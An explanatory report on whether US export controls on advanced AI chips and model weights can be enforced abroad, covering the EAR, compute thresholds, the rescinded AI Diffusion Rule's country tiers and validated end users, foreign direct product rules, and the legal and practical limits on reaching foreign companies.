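# Can export controls on AI model weights and computing power be enforced abroad?

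## What is an export control, and what does it take to enforce one?

An export control is a law that requires government permission to transfer certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain foreign places or people. Many such laws cover "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls these items through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Since October 2022, BIS has used these regulations to limit China's access to the chips used to train and run advanced artificial intelligence. In January 2025, it issued a rule extending the regulations to trained models, but it never enforced that rule.

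Under Executive Order 14434, US rules now use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to a footnote in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The meaning is the same, and this report uses "AI".

### How the regulations work

The EAR cover far more items than they restrict. According to BIS's *Part 734*, which defines their scope, they apply to every item in the United States, every US-origin item wherever it is, and some foreign-made items that contain US parts or come from US technology. An "item" can be a physical commodity, software or "technology", which roughly means technical know-how. The regulations don't cover published information or software, so a model that its developer has posted online for anyone to download is generally outside their scope.

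Whether an item inside the scope needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. To classify the item, the exporter looks for it on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a short code. In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. In 4E091, the former entry for model weights, the 4 stood for computers and the E for technology. The 3A090 entry, printed in full in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), gives the reason for control (mainly "regional stability"), the destinations that require a licence, the available exceptions, and the performance figures that bring a chip under control. Items that are within the scope but on no entry are labelled EAR99, and most can be exported without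 a licence.

A licence is BIS's authorisation for an export or other regulated activity, and the exporter has to apply for it. A licence exception is a standing permission, which BIS's *Part 772* (definitions) describes as an authorisation to export under stated conditions where a licence would otherwise be necessary. An official reviews the transaction before BIS grants a licence, but an exporter using an exception usually judges for itself whether it meets the conditions, and BIS may never look at the shipment unless the exception also requires a notice or a report.

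The regulations apply to four kinds of act, including exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. If a company ships a controlled chip from California to Singapore, that is an export. If the buyer sends the chip on to Malaysia, that is a re-export, even though the second trip doesn't pass through the United States. If the Malaysian owner then hands it to a different user in Malaysia, or puts it to a different use, that is an in-country transfer. Each step may need its own authorisation.

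The fourth act, the deemed export, happens when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there. A conversation or a look at a screen can be enough. BIS treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. BIS's *Deemed Exports* notes that US citizens, permanent residents and "protected individuals" are exempt. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so their everyday work can raise licensing questions. The January 2025 rule addressed this by exempting disclosures to regular employees of companies from the United States and 18 partner countries and territories.

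### What the exporter has to know

Some licence requirements depend only on the item and the destination. A seller who ships a 3A090 chip to China without authorisation can face a civil penalty whatever the seller believed. Other requirements apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of certain facts. The November 2026 rule, for example, requires a licence when an exporter knows that chips will go to a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries.

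"Knowledge" is broader here than in everyday speech. BIS's definition includes awareness of a "high probability" that a fact exists or will come about. The authorities can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of facts. So a distributor who receives an order for a thousand servers from a trading company with no data centre, and deliberately asks no questions, may well "know" where the servers are going. NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog, calls high probability "an equal alternative to actual knowledge". The bar is higher for criminal liability, where prosecutors must show that the person acted wilfully.

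The broad definition helps the government, but the government still has to show what a particular person was aware of at a particular time. The evidence for that is mostly emails, invoices and testimony. When the buyer, the broker and the data centre are all abroad, most of the evidence is abroad too.

### Model weights, and how they differ from chips

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the January 2025 rule, describes how developers create a model. They first design an architecture, the arrangement of mathematical operations that will turn inputs into outputs, and write it in code. At that stage the outputs are largely meaningless. They then train the model by feeding large quantities of data through it while an algorithm adjusts its numerical parameters, called weights, until the outputs improve. The largest models have hundreds of billions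 of weights or more. Anyone who has the file containing the weights, enough chips and the supporting code can run the model.

Weights differ from source code. Programmers write source code and can read each other's, but weights are produced by training, and reading them reveals very little about what the model will do. Weights are also much harder to replace. BIS points out that architectures and supporting code are often public, or can be reverse engineered, which may be significantly easier than training a new set of weights. Most of what a developer spends on chips, electricity and data goes into producing the weights file, which is the argument for controlling that file and not the code.

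A customer who uses a model through a website or a programming interface sends requests to the developer's servers and gets answers back, but does not receive the weights. The developer can log the requests, refuse some of them and close the account. It loses these controls over someone who has a copy of the weights and can retrain the model, remove its safeguards and run it unobserved. The 2025 rule followed this distinction. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), part of an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the rule's conditions for approved data-centre operators, which stated that access through a programming interface was not prohibited.

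A chip is in one place at a time and has to travel by road, sea or air. A stock count will show if one is missing from a warehouse, and an inspector can visit a data centre to check that the machines on the invoice are in the racks. These checks don't work for a model's weights, because weights are stored in files that can be copied without removing the original. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. That fits on a drive the size of a matchbox, and a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in about 13 minutes.

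Under BIS's rules, sending unclassified technology or software abroad does not count as an export if end-to-end encryption of a set standard protects it and nobody intentionally stores it in an arms-embargoed country. The rules instead control access, so giving someone a decryption key or password, knowing that this will release the contents without authorisation, requires the same permission as giving them the contents. This is sensible for companies that keep data on servers around the world, but it also means that someone can breach the controls by sending a short string of characters, which customs officers will not see.

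### The two quantities the rules count

US rules have used two measures of computing power to decide which chips, buyers and models to cover. The measures are easy to confuse because both count arithmetic operations.

Total processing performance (TPP) measures how fast a chip can work. BIS defines it as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations a chip can do, in trillions per second. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which the industry counts as two operations, so the formula multiplies by 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak of about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second with 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or about 15,800. With 16-bit numbers it runs at half the speed, but the bit length doubles, so its TPP is the same.

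The 3A090 entry covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H100 has more than three times that. It also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance per unit of area is high enough. Because TPP can be added up across chips, a rule can also apply to the total for a buyer, a country or a building. The November 2026 rule sets its threshold for data centres at 12 million TPP, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 758 H100s.

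The 4E091 entry covered unpublished weights from models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025). Operations here are the calculations used to train a model. The entry excluded closed models less powerful than the best model with public weights. Engineers commonly estimate a language model's total training operations as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. By that estimate, a model with one trillion weights exceeds the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

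By a rough calculation, 30,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak would perform 10^26 operations in a little over three months. At the same percentage of peak, 758 H100s would take more than ten years.

The two measures also differ in how easily an outsider can check them. Anyone with the data sheet and an accurate count of the chips can work out a data centre's TPP. The total computing power used in training is in the developer's own logs, and the finished weights do not reliably record it. An official who found a file of weights on a foreign server could measure its size and test what the model can do, but would have to infer how much computing power went into training it.

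### Four tests of enforceability

Companies that intend to comply will often change what they do as soon as a rule appears. A control deters everyone else only if someone is likely to detect a breach, the government can prove it and tie it to a person or company within its reach, and the punishment is large enough.

Detection abroad depends partly on other governments. US law authorises BIS to check buyers before it grants a licence and to verify shipments after they arrive, but BIS's regulations require its officials to respect the host country's laws as far as possible. To prove a violation, the US government must show that the item was controlled, that the act was unauthorised and, for many rules, that the accused had "knowledge". Enforcement must also reach the violator, which is as much a practical matter as a legal one. A cloud company that wants to keep buying American chips has far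 more to lose than a shell company that has already closed.

The first three questions multiply. For someone weighing up a breach purely as a matter of profit, the control deters only if:

chance of detection × chance of proof × chance of reaching the offender × penalty > gain from the breach

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three chances is one in two. Then one breach in eight leads to a penalty, and the penalty has to be more than eight times the gain. If any one of the chances is close to zero, no realistic fine is large enough. The formula is crude, since people misjudge risks and some managers would never break the law, whatever the gain. The penalty should also include losses other than fines. Under the November 2026 rule, data centres that go on serving Chinese customers without a licence risk "future export restrictions", and for a business built on American chips, losing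 its supply could cost more than any fine a court would impose.

### Where the rules stand

As of December 2026, the United States requires licences to send advanced AI chips to China and a number of other countries, and to supply chips to data centres anywhere abroad that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It has no standing entry on its control list for model weights. The only one it ever had, 4E091, stayed on the books for 22 months without enforcement. Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but that month BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and promised to rescind it formally, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records. The rescission took another year and a half, and in August 2026 the BIS definition of "model weights" still referred readers to 4E091.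 The main dates are:

- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide licensing for advanced chips and the first control on model weights.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the rule.
- June 2026: The US government places two Anthropic models under an export control order, which lasts 18 days.
- 19 November 2026: BIS formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights and introduces the remote access rule for data centres.

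## What did the compute tiers require, and of whom?

The AI Diffusion Rule is the most complete attempt yet to base export controls on compute tiers, which are legal bands set by an amount of computing power. BIS never enforced it, so nobody knows how companies would have behaved under it. But the rule's text sets out in detail who would have had to count chips and training operations and who would have had to vouch for the numbers.

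In the rule's preamble, BIS said it wanted the weights of the strongest American models to be stored abroad only under strict security, and clusters of chips large enough to train such models to go only to countries with a low risk of diversion (goods ending up with a forbidden user). It therefore required a licence to send advanced chips or covered weights to any country, including close allies, and then made exceptions for low-risk trade.

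### Three groups of countries

The exceptions depended first on the country. The law firm Covington sorts the world under the rule into three tiers:

- **Partner countries:** the United States and 18 others. Ten are in the European Union (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland), and the rest are the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand.
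- **Arms-embargoed countries:** Macau and the 23 countries in Country Group D:5, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.
- **The middle tier:** every other country, including India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Israel, Switzerland and 17 of the 27 members of the European Union.

BIS chose as partners countries whose governments had measures against the diversion of advanced technology and whose local firms were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served the shared security interests of the United States and its allies. For the arms-embargoed countries, BIS kept its existing restrictions and would normally refuse a licence.

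The requirements depended on where a data centre's owner was headquartered as well as where the data centre was. If a Chinese company owned a data centre in Malaysia, BIS would treat an application to supply it like an application to ship to China. An Indian company's data centre in Frankfurt could not use the exception for partner countries, although a German company's data centre in the same city could. A seller therefore had to find out who ultimately owned its customer, which is harder than checking a delivery address.

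### How many chips a buyer could have

Buyers headquartered and located in partner countries faced no limit on how much computing power they could buy. Each had to give its supplier a one-time certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips to companies from outside the partner group or rent them to such companies for training covered models. The supplier had to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer's total reached 253,000,000 TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

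In the middle tier, small orders needed no licence. Sellers could ship each buyer up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, provided they shipped directly, not through a distributor. They had to notify BIS in advance of any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP, about 200 H100s. BIS meant the annual limit to be far below what a developer needs for a frontier model. At 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak, 1,700 H100s would take almost five years to perform 10^26 operations.

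Covington points out that these small orders did not count towards any national limit. The annual limit applied to each ultimate parent company, so ten unrelated companies in one country could each have bought the maximum in 2025, 2026 and 2027, for a total of about 51,000 H100s. If one person had secretly controlled all ten, the purchases would have broken the limit, but the certificates would not have shown it.

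For larger orders, the seller could apply for a licence. BIS would presume approval until a middle-tier country reached its allocation of 790,000,000 TPP for 2025 to 2027, about 50,000 H100s, and would refuse applications after that. BIS could raise the allocation by up to 100 per cent if the country's government gave assurances about protecting the chips. Each application had to include a purchase order, which made it harder for a company to reserve allocation for chips it had no firm plan to buy.

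BIS planned to keep the national tally by adding up the licences it had granted. But the rule also defined the allocation as an installed base, so chips that owners lost, broke or resold would no longer count. A licence does not record what happens to a chip after delivery, so BIS would have needed later reports from owners, or visits to their data centres, to keep the tally accurate.

### Validated end users

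A company that wanted more chips could apply to become a validated end user, a data-centre operator that BIS approves in advance. AGORA's copy of the rule sets out two versions of this status.

Companies from partner countries could apply for universal status, which let them build data centres anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries with a single approval. They had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in partner countries and could put no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

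An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could place up to 500,000 of them abroad, including up to 250,000 in the middle tier and no more than 70,000 in any one middle-tier country. The 70,000 limit was higher than the licence allocation for that whole country, and chips under universal status did not count towards the allocation. A middle-tier government that wanted a large data centre quickly would have had a strong reason to invite an American company to build it.

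National status was open to companies from the middle tier too, but each approval covered one country. A company's ceiling in each country rose from 633 million TPP at the start of 2025 (about 40,000 H100s) to 5.064 billion TPP in 2027 (about 320,000). BIS estimated that these limits would keep each company about 12 months behind the largest clusters. Applicants had to name their customers and explain how they could verify that chips had stayed in the country, such as by timing signals to nearby secure servers. Approval also depended on an arrangement between the two governments.

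Both kinds of validated end user had to:

- report every six months on the chips in each facility, including those lost, damaged or resold;
- keep records for five years and let BIS inspect them on site;
- have an accredited outside assessor certify each year that the data centre met US government security standards;
- report any theft or loss in transit within 30 days.

The physical security rules banned windows in server areas and required either a guard patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. A company that broke the conditions could lose its status and its access to further chips.

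Validated end users also needed BIS's permission to train a covered model outside the partner countries, or to rent out computing power for that purpose to a company based outside them. The chip ceilings alone would not have prevented such training. At 40 per cent of peak performance, 40,000 H100s reach 10^26 operations in about ten weeks, so even the lowest ceiling for national status left room for a covered training run. The restriction depended on the company's promise about how it would use its machines, and BIS could not verify compliance by counting chips.

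### Which models the control covered

To apply the 4E091 threshold of 10^26 operations, a developer had to count the operations used in the main training run and any later training, such as fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset), but not those used to collect and select the data.

The engineers' rule of six operations per weight adds together two steps, according to the entry's technical notes. For each piece of training data, a simple model performs about two operations per weight to produce an output and another four to work out how to adjust the weights.

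Developers also train models on text that other models have generated. If more than 10 per cent of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to count the operations that generated the data as well. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. Without this provision, a developer could have done much of the computation in one model, trained a second on its output and counted only the operations used to train the second.

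The control did not apply to published weights. BIS knew of no published model that had used more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that for the time being the benefits of open models to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risks. Nor did it see any point in restricting a closed model if anyone could download a better one. The entry therefore had a floor that rose with the best published model, or, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* puts it, a scale that could "float upwards". In effect:

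threshold = the larger of 10^26 and F

F is the number of operations a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one. Capability meant performance on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". F would rise when someone published a stronger model but would not fall when someone published a more efficient training method.

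The same floor helped to set how much more a company could train a published model before the result became subject to export controls. The limit was 2.5 × 10^25 additional operations or 25 per cent of F, whichever was higher. The preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, which would have mattered to any developer whose extra training fell between the two figures.

A developer compared F with the number of operations it had used in training, regardless of how well its model performed. A developer with a secret, much better training method could have used fewer than F operations to build a model stronger than any published one, and the control would not have applied. It would have needed a licence, however, for a mediocre model on which it had wasted a great deal of computing power. BIS called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures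 as they became available.

### Where covered weights could go

BIS would have presumed denial for any recipient headquartered outside the partner countries, so an Indian or Brazilian company would have faced the same presumption as a Chinese one. BIS reasoned that a single diversion could give a terrorist group permanent access to all of a model's capabilities, and that stopping the weights from spreading further would be hard.

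Companies from partner countries could receive covered weights without a licence, even at a facility in a middle-tier country. The facility had to meet the same security standards as a validated end user's data centre. These included annual outside certification, staff vetting, storage on dedicated devices and limits on how fast data could leave. A Japanese company's data centre in Malaysia could qualify, but a Malaysian company's could not, however good its security. Validated end users could also fine-tune a covered model outside the partner countries, using up to 25 per cent as many operations as its original training. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, that allowed another 5 × 10^25.

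Under this exception, the buyer's certificate and the report to BIS were required only for chips. An American developer could have sent covered weights to a qualifying German company without notifying BIS. BIS could have obtained the security assessor's certificate, but it would have described the building and its systems, not which models had arrived there.

### A developer works out whether its model is covered

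Suppose a developer has trained a closed model with one trillion weights on 14 trillion tokens. By the rule of six, that took 8.4 × 10^25 operations, and fine-tuning added 0.6 × 10^25. The total is 9 × 10^25, so the model appears to be below the threshold.

However, about 14 per cent of the training operations used text generated by the developer's previous model, which it never published. Training that model took 4 × 10^25 operations, and generating the text took another 0.2 × 10^25. The developer has to add both, which brings the total to 1.32 × 10^26. If the share had been 9 per cent, the developer would have added nothing, and the model would have stayed outside the control.

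The developer must then consider the best published model. Suppose another company could match that model with 0.8 × 10^26 operations. Because this is below 10^26, the published model makes no difference. The developer's model is covered, and BIS would presume denial if the developer applied to send the weights to an Indian company.

Six months later, a competitor publishes a stronger model, and matching it would take 1.5 × 10^26 operations. The threshold rises to that figure, which puts the developer's model below it. The developer can now send the same file to the same Indian company without a licence under 4E091, although other restrictions, such as those on military users, still apply.

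To act on this change, the developer has to trust the figure of 1.5 × 10^26. If the true value of F is 1.3 × 10^26, the export is a violation. Working out F means choosing benchmarks, deciding which published model is best, and estimating how much compute it would take to match that model with methods the developer may never have used. BIS let exporters either classify the model themselves, relying on BIS guidance or any technical opinions the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy had published, or ask BIS to classify it.

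### Who would measure, certify and check

| Band | Who measures | Who certifies or reports | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders: 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year (1,700 H100s) | The buyer, adding up deliveries from all its suppliers | The buyer certifies that it is within the limit; the seller sends BIS a copy within 30 days of export | BIS, by comparing certificates from different sellers |
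| Single shipments of 3.2 million TPP (200 H100s) | The seller | The seller notifies BIS before shipping | BIS, before the chips leave |
| Country allocation: 790 million TPP (50,000 H100s) | BIS, from its licences | The applicant supplies a purchase order and the total TPP | BIS on paper; only an inspection would show what is installed |
| National validated end users: 633 million to 5,064 million TPP (40,000 to 320,000 H100s) | The operator | The operator reports chips twice a year; an outside assessor certifies security annually | BIS, through records and site visits |
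| Universal validated end users: 50, 25 and 7 per cent limits | The operator, across its whole corporate group | As for national status | BIS, but only with a reliable count of the group's chips worldwide |
| Model weights: 10^26 operations or F | The developer | The developer classifies the model, or asks BIS to | Someone with access to the training logs and an agreed value for F |

For most of the chip bands, at least two parties would have held part of the evidence. A buyer that understated its purchases would have risked being caught through a supplier's records, and an inspector could have counted the machines. The percentage limits were harder to check, because a company can exceed 7 per cent in one country just by retiring old chips elsewhere.

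For weights, the developer held nearly all of the evidence of how many operations a training run had used. The outside security assessor would have had no reason to review that number, and the rule did not require anyone else to. BIS would have seen it if the developer requested a classification or an investigator demanded the logs, but a developer that wrongly concluded its model was exempt did not have to report that conclusion.

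### Why the government dropped the rule

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply. It said the requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new regulation, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* records that BIS issued three guidance documents alongside the decision, including advice to industry on preventing diversion.

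The country list illustrates the diplomatic objection. Poland, Portugal and Austria were in the middle tier while Germany, Spain and Italy were partners, although all six belong to the EU single market, where goods normally move freely. Under the rule, moving a server from Berlin to Warsaw would have been a re-export to a country with a ceiling.

The evidence on the burden is less clear. BIS estimated that the rule would add only 800 submissions, each taking an hour and a half or less on average. That estimate covered paperwork but not the cost of guards, outside assessors, staff vetting and chip inventories, or any sales that American companies would have lost once a country reached its allocation. BIS issued the rule without first consulting the public on a draft, as export control law allows. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) docket lists 67 comments, and the comment period was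 still open when the department announced its decision.

The case for the rule comes mainly from its preamble, where BIS cited public reporting that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries without licence requirements to buy controlled chips. If only some countries require a licence, buyers can move to one that doesn't, whereas a worldwide requirement lets officials see where large quantities are going. BIS also argued that releasing each generation of models in stages would give governments and developers time to understand its risks and build safeguards before the weights spread. It expected the rule to place little burden on most users, since it left open models alone and let people abroad keep using closed ones through apps and programming interfaces.

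Rescinding the rule also removed a restriction on cloud computing. Under the rule, cloud providers were to regard it as a warning sign if they were asked to train a covered model for a company from outside the partner countries, because the customer might then take the weights abroad. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* argues that this had effectively limited Chinese AI developers' ability to rent computing power, and that the rescission appeared to reopen that loophole.

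Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that BIS had also promised a replacement rule in May 2025. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule restored the earlier licence requirements for particular groups of countries and, citing the risk of diversion, added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. All five had been in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt from the new requirement in those countries if the seller reports the transaction.

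## How can a US rule bind a company in another country?

US export law applies to foreign companies mostly because of the items they handle. If a chip or a file is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), anyone who holds it has to follow them, whatever their nationality. Some rules depend instead on who owns the recipient or what the recipient will do with the item. The law covers foreign companies because they resell, install and rent out many of the chips, so a licence requirement for Malaysia or Brazil would achieve little if only companies in the United States had to obey it.

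### Rules that follow the item

A US-made item stays subject to the EAR no matter how many owners it has had or borders it has crossed. A dealer in Turkey may need a BIS licence to send a Texas-built server to Kazakhstan, even if the dealer has never done business with an American. The rule on deemed exports also has a counterpart abroad, so a Dutch engineer who shows controlled US technology to an Iranian colleague in Eindhoven may have re-exported it to Iran.

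Foreign products often contain American parts. Under the "de minimis" rule, such a product is outside the regulations if controlled US content makes up no more than 25 per cent of its value, or 10 per cent for a few destinations such as Iran and North Korea. If a German machine worth $400,000 contains $80,000 of controlled American components, the share is 20 per cent, so under this rule the manufacturer can ship it to India but not to Iran. The manufacturer does the calculation itself and keeps a record of its method.

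This works for machines because their parts have prices, but it is hard to apply to a model. If a company in Singapore fine-tunes an American model, the training may change every weight, and no invoice shows how much of the new model's value is American.

BIS has abolished the threshold for some items, including a class of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, when the buyer will use them to make advanced chips. But the threshold still applies if the country that first exported the machine has put it on its own control list, as Japan did in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024. This exemption gives allies a reason to pass their own controls, because their manufacturers are then less exposed to the American one.

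The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use the foreign direct product rule to control a chip made in Taiwan with no American parts. The rule makes a foreign item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if the item is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is a product of US technology. BIS (2022) counts equipment used at any stage of production, including testing, as essential, so a single testing machine made with US technology can be enough to bring a chip under the rule.

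BIS has widened the rule several times. *Foreign Direct Product Rules*, a BIS question-and-answer page, dates one version to August 2020. That version concerned the Entity List, which names foreign companies and other bodies that suppliers need a licence to deal with. BIS used that version to stop foreign factories from making chips for Huawei. For AI chips, BIS at first limited the rule to certain destinations. The AI Diffusion Rule extended it worldwide, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule kept that extension.

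In December 2024, BIS also extended its controls to foreign chip-making equipment that contains any US-origin chip, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS. Because BIS counts chips made with American machines as US-origin, CSIS concludes that the rule treats "effectively all chips on earth" as American.

### Rules that follow the owner or the use

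Since October 2023, BIS has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company, wherever it is located, whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another arms-embargoed country. After BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, it was unclear whether this requirement still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed it does, because it predates the Diffusion Rule. Sending these chips to a Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore requires a licence, just as sending them to the parent does. The test is based on ownership, so it may not cover a Singapore company that someone in Beijing controls through loans or contracts.

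End-use controls depend on how the chips are used. Under the November 2026 rule, an operator in Malaysia that bought chips to serve local banks may need a licence if it later rents more than the permitted amount of computing power to a Chinese company. The change of use counts as an in-country transfer even though no chip has moved. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule binds whoever holds the chips, even if they had no part in the original sale, and that the de minimis thresholds do not apply. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the restrictions on shipping chips.

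The regulations also cover some work by American people and companies even when no American item is involved. In October 2022, for example, BIS told all "US persons" that they needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, according to CSIS. An American engineer at a foreign chip company had to comply even if the employer did not have to.

### A French model on its way to India

Suppose a French company trains a closed model in France, using 30,000 Nvidia H100s made in Taiwan. The training takes 2 × 10^26 operations, well above what is needed to match the best published model. The company then sends the weights to a bank in Mumbai. No American has taken part, and the weights have never been in the United States.

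The January 2025 rule would still have put this under BIS's authority, through a new foreign direct product rule in section 734.9(l) of the regulations.

1. **The chips are subject to the EAR.** They are on the control list under 3A090, and the factory in Taiwan made them with equipment derived from US technology. This step needed the worldwide extension of the chip rule. Under the older version, a chip going from Taiwan to France would have been outside it.
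2. **The chips are essential equipment for making the weights.** Section 734.9(l) treats a data centre as a kind of factory. BIS said that it would regard chips and servers as "major components" of the plant that produces a model.
3. **The weights are on the control list.** The model is unpublished and above the threshold, so 4E091 covers it.
4. **The transfer needs a licence.** Section 734.9(l) applied to every destination. Sending the file from France to India is a re-export, and because the bank's headquarters are outside the partner countries, BIS would have presumed denial.

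The exception for companies from partner countries would have covered a transfer to the French company's own subsidiary in Mumbai, if the facility there was secure enough. If the company had rented its chips in Virginia, BIS would not have needed section 734.9(l), because the file would have been an item in the United States.

The rule would still have applied if the bank had modified the model. It covered fine-tuned versions and quantised ones, in which the weights are stored less precisely to save space. BIS said the rule would apply even if the bank did the further training on chips outside US jurisdiction.

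The definition of "major component" includes any equipment used at any stage, so a French company that did 95 per cent of its training on uncontrolled chips and the rest on H100s would probably have been covered as well. BIS justified this breadth by pointing out that many foreign developers were using, or planned to use, chips made with US technology, and that weights are equally dangerous wherever they are trained.

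To penalise the French company, BIS would have had to establish the following:

| Fact | Main evidence | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| The company trained the model on controlled chips outside the United States | Sales records, the chips themselves | Partly in the United States |
| Training took more than 10^26 operations, and more than a developer would need to match the best published model | Training logs, benchmark results | France |
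| The weights were unpublished | A search of public sites | Anywhere |
| The company sent this file to India | Network logs, emails, witnesses | France and India |
| The bank's ultimate parent was outside the partner countries | Company registers | India |
| BIS had not authorised the transfer | BIS's own files | United States |

Section 734.9(l) lacked the "knowledge" test for destination that the chip rule contains, so to bring the weights under the EAR, BIS would not have had to show that the company knew where they were going.

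The operation count and the transfer are the hard parts to prove. Nvidia's sales records might show that the company owned 30,000 H100s. With that many chips, it could have passed the threshold within months, but it could also have spent the whole time training smaller models. Only the logs would show whether it trained a covered model.

BIS removed 4E091 in November 2026. Section 734.9(l) therefore no longer applies to anything, and the French company would now need no licence under it. The regulations also let two senior BIS officials notify a particular company that its foreign-made items are subject to the EAR, orally at first and in writing within two working days. But such a notice has to rest on one of the foreign direct product rules, and it is doubtful whether BIS could use it for French weights now that the rule for weights covers nothing.

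### Authority and power

International lawyers distinguish a state's authority to make rules about conduct abroad from its power to enforce them there. Many governments accept that a country may regulate some foreign conduct that affects its security, although they disagree about how close the connection must be. No country may send its police into another without that country's consent. US law authorises BIS to investigate abroad and require information from people there, so BIS could demand training logs from the French company. If the company refused, only the French authorities could search its offices, and they would need grounds under French law.

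US export rules can apply in places where the US cannot enforce them. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world risked breaking those rules, because Huawei had probably designed or made the chips with American technology. Chinese companies kept using them in China, where BIS has no means of stopping them.

For a foreign company that does not want to cooperate, the United States has to rely on pressure.

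BIS can cut off a company's supply by refusing licences, revoking approvals or issuing an order that forbids others from supplying it. BIS relies mostly on suppliers to stop the sales, and they have good reason to obey. The November 2026 rule relies on the threat of losing supply, and gives data centres that were already serving Chinese customers 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The threat is weaker against a company that has all the chips it needs or can buy them through a middleman.

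Putting a company on the **Entity List** warns suppliers everywhere, and combined with a foreign direct product rule it can also cut the company off from goods made outside the United States. But a listed company can set up a new company under another name. In September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap with its Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies together own 50 per cent or more. A distributor owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 25 per cent by another would be covered. BIS suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, a subsidiary that is not itself listed is not subject to these restrictions unless another rule covers it.

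The maximum civil fine for an export control violation is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The value of a chip shipment can be very large. The value of a transfer of weights is less clear, because a company that copies a file to its own foreign subsidiary may charge nothing for it. Collecting the fine is easy if the company itself has assets in the United States. If it has only an American subsidiary, the government may have to show that the subsidiary took part in the violation, since the law generally treats the two as separate legal persons.

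An executive who is safe at home may be arrested while travelling. In December 2018, Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, in Vancouver at the request of the United States. She fought extradition for almost three years and returned to China in September 2021 after a deal with US prosecutors. Extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. Meng's case met that condition because she was charged with fraud, which is also a crime in Canada. Sending model weights abroad without a US licence might not be a crime outside the United States.

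The US government can offer a host government more chips in return for stricter supervision, or threaten to allow it fewer. Under the January 2025 rule, according to AGORA's copy, companies could have lost national validated end user status if either government withdrew from the arrangement on which that status was based. A host government may still value a large data centre more than American goodwill. Pressure also strains diplomatic relations, which was one of the Commerce Department's reasons for abandoning the rule.

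### Why a chip buyer is easier to pressure than the holder of a file

These measures all work best on a company that expects to need something from the United States next year. A cloud company with 100,000 AI chips that replaces them every five years has to buy 20,000 a year to stay the same size. If its supply stops, it falls further behind its competitors every month. BIS can stop that supply without winning a court case, and the company knows this before it decides whether to break the rules.

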